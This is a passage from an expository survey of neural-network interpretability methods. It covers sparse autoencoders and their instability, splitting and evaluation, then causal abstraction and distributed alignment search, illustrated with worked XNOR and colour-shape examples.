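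Keeping single directions as the units would require one for each combination of word and role, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". With 50,000 words and 20 roles, that is a million directions, compared with 50,020 vectors for the words and roles separately. The imitation model also handled "scientist" as a subject after training only on sentences with the word in other positions, which a separate direction for each pair would give no reason to expect. Here the natural units are the fillers, the roles and the rule for combining them, and the directions follow from these. But the researcher still has to propose the roles, and even if the imitation is good, another set of roles might work as well.

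### The polytope objection

All the representations above leave open whether a direction has the same effect everywhere. Engels and colleagues mention a 2022 proposal by Sid Black and colleagues, *Interpreting neural networks through the polytope lens*, to base interpretation on regions of the input space. In a network built from linear maps and ReLU, each neuron is either on or off for a given input. Inputs with the same on/off pattern form a *polytope*, a region with flat sides where the whole network is a single linear function.

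The two-neuron network that computes the absolute value of x has two such regions. Adding 1 to x raises the output by 1 if x is positive, but lowers it by 1 if x is negative and stays negative. The same direction can therefore have opposite effects in different regions. The 2022 proposal is to look for regions with few boundaries, where a linear description is more likely to hold.

This objection follows from how ReLU networks work, so it does not depend on an experiment. It is less exact for current language models, because attention and smooth functions like Swish have no sharp boundaries. The effect of a direction can still change gradually across activation space, so a steering result applies to the range of activations tested.

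## Sparse autoencoder features as units

Most of the directions discussed so far came from a concept a researcher already had in mind, such as grammatical number. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is instead meant to learn the whole list of directions from the activations alone.

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would recover a network's own variables. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of units as *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic. The paper found that SAE latents fall short on completeness and atomicity, and other experiments cast doubt on uniqueness. A theory from October 2026 predicts a more favourable result, and experiments on two models support it.

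### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let h be an activation vector with n entries. An SAE with m latents, where m is usually many times n, computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder (the first line) produces one number for each latent. The function σ turns negative numbers into zeros, and training pushes most of the others to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec. Each latent therefore has two vectors. Its reading vector, a row of W_enc, determines when it is active, and its writing vector, a column of W_dec called the decoder direction, determines what it adds to the reconstruction. The two can differ for the reasons given earlier for "plural" and "past tense".

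Leask and colleagues write the loss as

‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z) + αL_aux

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. It weights each part of the activation by its size, whether or not later layers use it. S(z) grows as more latents become active, so the second term rewards describing each activation with few latents. λ sets how much accuracy to trade for this sparsity. The third term, L_aux, appears only in some versions. A latent that is never active gets no training signal, so L_aux trains such latents to reconstruct what the active ones leave out.

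The number of active latents is the most direct choice for S, but gradient descent can't minimise it because a small change to the parameters usually leaves it the same. Early SAEs used the sum of the activations instead, which makes activations too small. If a latent's activation should be 3 and λ is 1, training minimises (3 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = 2.5. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers fix the length of each decoder direction at 1.

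Newer versions limit the number of active latents more directly. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest latents for each activation. BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch of activations, so some can use more latents than others. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and set anything below it to zero. None of these losses depends on the network's output, so a latent can lower the loss without playing any part in the network's computation.

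### When "blue square" beats "blue" plus "square"

Leask and colleagues illustrate a problem with sparsity using a network that represents the colour and shape of an object. There are three colours and three shapes. Suppose that each has its own direction of length 1, that all six directions are orthogonal, and that the activation for a blue square is

h = blue + square

One dictionary has six latents, one for each of the three colours and three shapes. Another has nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. The second dictionary's "blue square" latent has the direction (blue + square)/√2, so it needs an activation of √2 to reconstruct h.

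| Dictionary | Active latents for a blue square | Reconstruction error | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six latents | "blue" at 1, "square" at 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Nine latents | "blue square" at 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, and the nine-latent dictionary is sparser by either measure. An SAE with nine latents therefore gets a lower loss by learning the combinations, even if the network computes colour and shape separately and later layers use them separately. None of the nine latents stands for "blue". An SAE with only six latents can't learn all nine combinations, so the size of the dictionary partly determines which variables a researcher finds.

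The advantage of the nine-latent dictionary shrinks as the strengths of colour and shape vary more freely, because its reconstructions become less accurate. For example, a pale blue square might have the activation 0.5 × blue + square. The six latents still rebuild it exactly, but the closest approximation from the "blue square" latent alone is 0.75 × blue + 0.75 × square, which leaves a squared error of 0.125.

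### Splitting and absorption

*Feature splitting* happens when several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace a broad latent from a smaller one. Leask and colleagues give the example of a latent for base64, a way of writing any data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE it split into three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Splitting on its own could be harmless, since a researcher may want either level of detail.

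*Absorption* is more misleading because the broad latent remains but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The model's activation for "lion" contains both the general direction and the specific one. If the "lion" latent's decoder direction includes some of the general one, that latent alone can reconstruct both, and the loss is lower when the general latent stays off. A researcher who looks at the texts that activate the general latent will see only words that start with L and will not notice that "lion" is missing.

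The network probably represents the first letter of "lion" as usual, with the SAE recording it in a different latent. Calling the original latent "words that start with L, except 'lion'" also fits the data, but Harding's condition on error rules out this kind of redescription.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for gaps of this kind without deciding in advance what each latent means. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a latent and had it write 10 similar ones. The latent's *sensitivity* is the share of new texts that activate it. They tested latents from an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 tested latents that had very good automated descriptions, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges rated a sample of the new texts that failed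 to activate their latent, and found 79% indistinguishable from real activating texts, compared with 83% for texts that did activate the latent.

Gaps this large affected only about 6% of the well-described latents. But average sensitivity fell as SAEs became wider, in seven SAE variants. Tian and colleagues had to exclude latents that were rare or did not respond to shortened texts, which removed 79% of the latents in the widest SAEs. The remaining latents may be simpler than average, so the study could have missed many gaps.

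### What a larger dictionary adds

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. The "loss recovered" column in the table below shows how well GPT-2 predicts text when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. It is 100% if the predictions are as good as with the real activation, and 0% if they are as bad as when the activation is set to all zeros.

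| Latents | Active at once, on average | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The largest SAE has 128 times as many latents as the smallest, but its error is still more than 40% of the smallest SAE's error. The last doubling of the number of latents lowered the error by only 6%.

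Leask and colleagues tested whether the larger SAEs captured new information or only divided the same information more finely. Their method, *stitching*, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent is *novel*, because it carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent is a *reconstruction latent*, which probably duplicates information already in the smaller SAE. Removing its counterparts from the smaller SAE should then reverse the loss in reconstruction quality.

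Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the researchers sorted latents by direction. They counted a latent in the larger of two GPT-2 SAEs as novel if its cosine similarity with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". On text where it is active, the smaller SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's error rises from 2.23 to 2.52.

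Leask and colleagues turned each SAE into the next larger one in small steps, from 768 latents up to 12,288, by adding novel latents and then swapping groups of reconstruction latents. Reconstruction improved on average at each step, so the smaller SAEs are clearly incomplete. This does not prove that every SAE is incomplete, but in GPT-2 the error was still falling, more and more slowly, at the largest size.

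### Latents made of other latents

If latents can be combinations like "blue square", it should be possible to take them apart. Leask and colleagues tried this by training a second SAE, called a *meta-SAE*, on the decoder directions of the first. They used the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE as training examples. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each direction.

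For example, the latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The meta-latents explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. In another test, a language model was given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and had to pick that latent's description from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Since the other four descriptions belonged to random latents, a rough match in topic would often have been enough.

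The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. So the same parts appeared whether an SAE was trained on GPT-2's activations or on the directions of a larger SAE. This is stronger evidence than the Einstein example because it doesn't depend on whether the parts seem plausible to people.

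However, the listed parts leave nearly half the variance in "Einstein" unexplained. The test is also purely geometric. Nobody changed the "Germany" part of "Einstein" to see whether GPT-2 would then describe Einstein as being from another country. The directions may also overlap because texts about Einstein often mention Germany.

### The same data with a different seed

An SAE starts from random parameters set by a number called the seed. If SAEs found a unique set of units, the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on an MLP block of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. The order of latents is arbitrary, so they paired the latents of the two SAEs with an algorithm that maximizes the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched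 the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Two SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. Across nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, two seeds shared 30%. Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training.

Unshared latents are less interpretable on average, but many have good descriptions. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The latent matched to it in the other SAE responds to short groups of characters inside longer words, and the two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.10. Anyone who trained only the second SAE would probably not have found the first latent.

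Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features the network truly uses. Their result rules out treating one SAE's latents as the unique set of features. But two SAEs can differ because each has found a different part of a larger set, in which case the individual latents could still be features the network uses.

### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

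Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other SAEs had a latent with a similar decoder direction, again meaning a cosine of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents were *stable*, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%. The average latent reappeared in about three quarters of the other SAEs.

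This looks much better than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match.

The unstable latents mattered less. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them because they were active less often. Descriptions of the unstable latents tended to be about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4%, compared with 32% for stable latents.

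With longer training, the instability levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE affected it more than training length did.

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on the sum | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
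| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The oldest design is by far the most stable, but it reconstructs activations less accurately. As with principal component analysis, stability alone does not show that the units are right.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that unstable latents are often different ways of covering the same subspace. Suppose a variable fills a plane, as the circle of weekdays does. Three latents at 120 degrees to each other can reconstruct any point in the plane. An SAE trained with another seed might learn the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees. Each latent's closest counterpart then has a cosine of only 0.5, so none of them match, but both SAEs describe the same plane, which makes the plane the better unit in this case.

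They tested whether this could happen in training by making artificial data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were generic, and the other twenty lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the generic directions in nearly every run, but the latents for the directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the subspace spanned by one SAE's unstable latents accounted for the unstable latents of other SAEs almost as well as for its own.

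The "lower-rank" subspaces in GPT-2 are still large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, or roughly 450 to 500 of 768 dimensions. The subspace in the artificial example was a single plane. Agreement on a subspace as large as GPT-2's narrows the choice of units much less than agreement on a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have shown one way instability can arise and have not explained every unstable latent.

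*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect SAEs to agree more on subspaces than on directions. Reordering and rescaling latents are the only changes that leave an SAE exactly equivalent, but latents that are active together can often be replaced by mixtures of each other with little loss in performance. Studies that compare only a few seeds can also be imprecise. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), which matches latents by when they are active, having only five seeds contributed about twice as much uncertainty as the choice of test documents.

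### A theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that the units exist, then work out what SAEs should find. They suppose that there are M *atoms*, each with its own direction, and that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K of these directions, each with a positive strength. The directions must also differ enough that one can tell from an activation which atoms it contains.

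Their first theorem assumes that the atoms occur in every combination of K and that their strengths vary freely within each combination. Under these assumptions, no other exact dictionary can use fewer than K directions per activation, and any with fewer than M directions in total must use at least 2K for some activations.

The theorem assumes that strengths vary freely. In the colour example, every colour and shape had a strength of exactly 1, which is why the nine-latent dictionary needed only one active latent instead of two. Pale blue squares would have made that dictionary inexact. Whether real SAEs learn atoms or combinations therefore depends on how freely strengths vary in real activations, which the theorem does not establish.

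Another theorem, the *recovery principle*, covers SAEs with fewer latents than there are atoms. If training succeeds and the number of active latents is right, the SAE recovers the most common atoms, and a larger SAE recovers those and some rarer ones. The guarantee is fairly weak, because it covers an atom only if its frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all the atoms too rare to get a latent. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², an SAE with 10,000 latents is guaranteed to recover only on the order of 100 atoms. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs did much better than this on simulated data.

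The theory makes three predictions that go against the usual view of SAEs. Peng and colleagues tested them on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which people use for tasks such as search.

- **Latents should persist as SAEs grow.** Of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% (Gemini) and 69.4% (Nemotron) had matches in all five larger SAEs.
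- **SAEs trained on different data should share latents.** Pairs of SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal components the share was at most 15%, and usually about 1%, so similarity between the datasets does not explain the overlap.
- **Broad latents lost to splitting should return in larger SAEs.** This happened with a latent for words that start with "a". The table gives the share of test words that activate it in three Gemini SAEs.

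| Latents in the SAE | Words in "ah-" | "ab-" | "ap-" | "as-" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", latents that mix several atoms. The smallest SAE has one latent for the whole family. The middle one has latents that mix "a-" with a more specific atom such as "ab-", so words starting with "ab-" no longer activate the general latent. The largest has enough latents to represent the general atom and the specific ones separately. We would not expect the broad latent to return if larger SAEs only divided everything more finely, so its return is good evidence for the theory.

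The same experiment suggests that dictionary size was not the only cause of splitting. The middle SAE could use 32 latents at a time, and the largest could use 128. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use 128 as well, the "a" latent was no longer lost and then regained.

### Whether the two sides really disagree

Most of these studies count two latents as the same if the cosine of their decoder directions is at least 0.7. That is far above the cosine expected by chance in thousands of dimensions, but it does not distinguish a latent for a single colour or shape from a latent for a combination. The "blue square" direction has a cosine of 0.707 with both "blue" and "square", so it counts as a match for either. A researcher could match each of the small dictionary's six latents to a different one of the nine combinations and report that 100% of them had persisted, although the larger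 dictionary has no latent for any single colour or shape.

Matching latents by when they activate avoids this mistake. If all the colours and shapes are equally common and independent, the correlation between "blue" and "blue square" is only 0.5. Peng and colleagues also matched latents this way, again with a threshold of 0.7. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 59.7% of latents persisted for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron, so the choice of matching rule accounts for little of the favourable result. It matters more for individual latents. For example, the general "a" latent in the middle SAE points almost exactly along the "a" atom, but does not activate on most words that start with "ab-".

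The larger difference is that the percentages have different denominators. Seventy percent of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, which is just over 2% of the latents in the largest SAE. Paulo and Belrose measured the share of all latents in a large SAE that reappear with another seed. Both findings can be true if a core of common latents appears in nearly every SAE, while a long tail of rarer ones varies from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues' results on GPT-2 are consistent with this, since their stable latents were active more than twice as often as the unstable ones.

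The findings on sparsity are harder to reconcile. Peng and colleagues blame splitting partly on allowing too few active latents, and believe this affected the large SAEs that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. But both seed studies found that allowing more active latents made SAEs agree less across seeds. The theory requires a number that is neither too low nor too high, and nobody knows that number for a language model.

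The kind of model may also matter. A text embedding summarises what a text is about, and it seems natural to represent that as a sum of topics. The residual stream of a language model also carries intermediate results for later layers, and a sum may describe these less well. Peng and colleagues leave the residual stream for future work, so their experiments do not show that Leask and colleagues were wrong about GPT-2.

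### Artificial data with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

When all the directions were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The three other types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. The BatchTopK SAE, for example, recovered only 3 of the 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

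The recovery principle would lead us to expect the second result. The first result is a problem for the principle's practical use, because most of the SAEs missed the atoms even though the atoms existed and the settings were right. The theorem applies to SAEs that come close to the lowest possible loss, and training does not always achieve that. Peng and colleagues used TopK SAEs, the type that did best here.

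A researcher who measured only how well these SAEs reconstruct the activations would have missed the difference. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar gap, stating in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

### SAEs on random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommended running every analysis on random networks too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random parameters. As a control, they also fed the trained models a new random vector each time a token appeared, instead of the token's usual vector.

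A language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents sampled from each SAE and was then tested on whether it could use the descriptions to tell which words activate each latent. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while scores for the control were close to chance. In the smallest model, latents from the trained version scored clearly better.

One explanation is that text itself has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. Suppose the input to a layer is Dz, where z lists which words or properties are present and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still find z. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs look sparser than they were, and did not settle which effect is more important.

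However, latents from random models tended to respond to one particular token at every depth, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represent something more abstract. Heap and colleagues say their result concerns the scores and does not show that SAEs learn nothing from training. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepts the result but attributes part of it to the method used to write and score the descriptions, and adds that SAEs may well be finding features of the data rather than of the model.

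Gerasimov and colleagues later distinguished trained GPT-2 from a random copy by training SAEs with different seeds on each and checking which latents reappeared. A large share of the latents reappeared in the trained model, while most of those in the random copy did not, although many still had descriptions with high scores. An interpretable latent that also reappears across seeds is therefore much better evidence of something learned than an interpretable latent alone.

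### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE and left the network unchanged. They trained SAEs with about 74,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and made three weakened versions. The first had random decoder directions that never changed. The second could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had a random encoder, except for the activation threshold.

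They compared these versions on several standard tests. In the probing test, the researcher uses a single latent to predict a property of a text, such as its topic or language. In the editing test, the researcher changes latents so that the model answers, for instance, that Paris is in Japan, without changing its answer about which language people speak there. The table gives the results for BatchTopK.

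| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder close to random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automated descriptions of latents scored 0.88 for an SAE whose decoder stayed close to its random initialization and 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the standard tests is not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

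That conclusion is sound, but the weakened SAEs did worse overall than the headline comparison suggests. The version that came closest to the fully trained SAE in probing was far behind it in editing, while another matched it in editing but did worse in probing. Across all the models and layers tested, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

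The most successful baseline is also only partly random. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction orthogonal to the starting direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so each latent could move a long way towards a real feature. The baseline's encoder could also learn when each latent should be active, which is all that the scores for automated descriptions measure. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

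The tests are imprecise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin) finds that two of the measures in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, should not be used at their usual settings. It also finds that the rest vary more between repeated runs, and separate good SAEs from bad ones less well, than researchers had assumed. A small gap between a trained SAE and a partly random one may therefore reflect a weak test. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

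### Latents that dominate the reconstruction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that researchers have collected measures for SAEs without first saying what the latents are for. Their answer is that the latents should form a set of *atomic interpretable units*, a coordinate system in which people can explain a model's behaviour. Ideally, each latent would stand for one concept and each concept would have one latent. From this they derive five criteria:

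- no two latents duplicate each other;
- the latents cover all the relevant concepts;
- each latent has a single meaning;
- no latent is permanently inactive;
- only a few latents are active on each input, so that a person can follow the explanation.

The criteria show why dictionary size matters. If there are too few latents, some concepts have no latent or have to share one, and if there are too many, the extra ones are inactive or duplicates. But the right size depends on which concepts a researcher wants to distinguish, and Zhang and Wang accept that whether a latent has a single meaning also depends on that choice.

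Zhang and Wang's main practical proposal is to weight latents by their share of the total activation when averaging description scores. Most studies weight every latent equally, although a few latents account for much of the total activation. They define a latent's *dominance* on an input as its activation divided by the sum of all the latents' activations. If three latents are active at 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose an SAE has 99 latents whose descriptions score 0.9, and one whose description scores 0.3 but which accounts for 30% of the activation. The ordinary average is 0.89, but the average weighted by dominance is 0.72.

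They also note that standard tests can miss a latent's second meaning. For example, a latent might respond to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but only on one token in 10,000. A random sample of test texts will probably contain neither, so a description that mentions only Socrates would not fail. Their measure, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), tests whether a description can distinguish high activations from low ones, and takes dominance into account.

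Zhang and Wang applied their measures to hundreds of SAEs. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents supplied 7.8% of the activation on each input, and in some SAEs they supplied over 30%. The most dominant latents were less interpretable than others and more likely to have near-duplicates. For GPT-2, sparser SAEs relied more on dominant latents in 17 of 18 combinations of size and type. Stronger sparsity may therefore sometimes concentrate the activation in a few broad latents, although it is meant to separate the activation into simpler parts.

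This is a serious problem for explaining a model's behaviour through its latents, because the latents that appear most often in such explanations are the least well understood. But dominance measures a latent's share of the activation, not its effect on the output, and later layers may use a barely active latent but not a strongly active one. Zhang and Wang say that their criteria are necessary but not sufficient for causal use, so a dictionary that met all five would still need interventions to show that the network uses its latents.

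## Causal alignments: testing a hypothesised variable against the network

In causal alignment, researchers start from a small causal model of the task and look for the part of the network that plays the role of each variable. If changing a variable turns the small model's answer from "yes" to "no", changing the matching part of the network should change the network's answer in the same way. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers instead get thousands of candidate variables and have to find out afterwards what the network does with them.

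The small model may come from psychology, as the XNOR circuit did, or from thinking about how a programmer would solve the task. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) first identified likely variables with a separate analysis and used causal alignment only to test them.

### When a small model describes a large one

Let L be the network (the low-level model) and H the small causal model (the high-level one). Run(L) is the list of values that L's variables take when it runs, and L_i is L under the intervention i. Comparing the two models requires two translations. The function τ turns a state of L into a state of H, and ω turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. H is an *exact transformation* of L if

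τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same state as translating the intervention and running the small model.

This definition allows very strange translations. *Constructive abstraction* is stricter. The researcher sorts the network's variables into separate groups, one for each variable in H, and may leave some ungrouped. For each variable X in H, a function π_X turns the values in its group, Π_X, into a value of X. These functions determine both translations, because τ applies each one to its group, and ω maps setting a whole group to setting the corresponding variable.

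In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues prove that any such alignment breaks down into three steps: ignoring some variables, merging others into one, and treating several values of a merged variable as the same. The last step is a problem if later parts of the network respond differently to those values.

### The XNOR circuit in a ReLU network

Geiger and colleagues, who devised the XNOR example, also built a small network that implements it. The network takes four numbers and should answer "true" if both pairs match or both pairs differ. Its first hidden layer is

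h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)

h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

At most one of h1 and h2 is positive, so their sum is a = |x1 − x2|. Similarly, h3 + h4 is b = |x3 − x4|. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The last step adds the first two, subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, and applies ReLU again:

output = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

Zero means "true", and any positive value means "false". If both pairs match, a, b and the output are all 0. If only the first pair matches, the output is b − 0.99b = 0.01b, which is positive. If both pairs differ, the subtracted part is usually larger, so ReLU returns 0.

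The alignment assigns h1 and h2 to the circuit's variable B1, and h3 and h4 to B2. It does not include the second hidden layer. B1 is 1 ("the first pair matches") when h1 and h2 are equal, which in practice means both are 0. The table shows two interventions on the input 1, 1, 0, 2.

| Operation | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.02, "false" |
| Take h1 and h2 from an input with x1 = 1, x2 = 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, "true" |
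| Take only h1 from an input with x1 = 0, x2 = 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.02, "false" |

In the second row, a becomes 1 and b stays 2, so the output is ReLU(1 − 2.97) = 0. The circuit predicts the same answer because B1 changes from 1 to 0, so neither pair matches. The third row tests whether h1 alone could be B1. The source's first pair differs, so the circuit again predicts "true", but h1 is 0 in both inputs, so replacing it doesn't change the output. h1 alone therefore fails the test, and the unit in this network is a pair of neurons.

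The alignment covers only values that some input produces. Setting h1 and h2 both to 1 would make them equal, which should mean "match", but a would be 2 and the network would classify the pair as different. The function for B1 therefore has to be undefined for values that no input produces. Interchange interventions on a whole group avoid this problem because they insert only values that the group takes on some input.

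The network can also be wrong on ordinary inputs. Suppose both pairs differ and a is the larger difference. The output is positive, and therefore wrong, when

a − b > 0.99(a + b)

which simplifies to a > 199b. For example, the input 200, 0, 1, 0 gives 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, or "false", while the circuit says "true". For whole numbers from 0 to 199 the alignment is exact. Replacing 0.99 with 0.999 would raise the limit from 199 to 1,999, but with exactly 1 the output would always be zero and the network would answer "true" to everything. The circuit treats all differences between two numbers as the same value, and the network does so only approximately.

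### Variables spread over several neurons

Someone designed this network to keep each variable in its own neurons. Training rarely produces anything so tidy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network that computes whether two bits are both 1:

h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2

h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2

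output = h1 + h2 − 1.8

Only the input 1, 1 produces a positive output (0.08), which means "true". Suppose a researcher thinks h1 holds the first bit. If it does, running the network on 0, 1 with h1 set to its value from 1, 1 should change the answer to "true". But with h1 at 0.60 and h2 still at 0.94, the output is −0.26, so the answer stays "false".

The researcher looked for the right variables in the wrong coordinates, since this hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating it back gives y1 = 0.94h1 + 0.34h2, which equals x1, and a second coordinate equal to x2. If the researcher swaps y1 and then returns to the original coordinates, the neurons hold 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is 0.08, as predicted.

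Researchers therefore apply an invertible *alignment map* to the activations before sorting them into groups, and usually require the map to be a rotation. Some restriction is necessary. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can align any network that solves a task with any algorithm for that task.

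### Distributed alignment search

In a real network nobody knows the rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns it by gradient descent. For the XNOR circuit, it works like this:

1. The researcher chooses a variable, such as B1, a place in the network, such as the first hidden layer, and the number of dimensions k that the variable may occupy.
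2. The researcher draws two inputs, a base and a source. Let the base be (A, A, B, C) and the source (D, E, F, F), where each letter is an object. The base's first pair matches and its second differs, so the normal answer is "false". With B1 from the source, neither pair matches, and the causal model predicts "true".
3. The network runs on both inputs. An orthogonal matrix R, random at first, multiplies both activation vectors. The first k entries of the source's rotated vector replace those of the base's, R⁻¹ turns the result back into ordinary activations, and the network runs on from there.
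4. Gradient descent adjusts R to make the network's output closer to the causal model's prediction. The network's own parameters stay fixed.
5. After training on many such pairs, the researcher fixes R and counts how often the network and the causal model agree on new pairs. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

In the example, swapping the whole activation would fail because the network would then output "false", its answer for the source. A swap can produce "true" only if R separates the first pair's relation from the second's.

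When k is 1, the swap in step 3 reduces to

h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base)v

where v is a direction of length 1. This gives the base activation the source's value along v and leaves everything orthogonal to v alone. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) learns one such direction for every layer and position in its sentence templates, and tests them on 100 held-out pairs of sentences.

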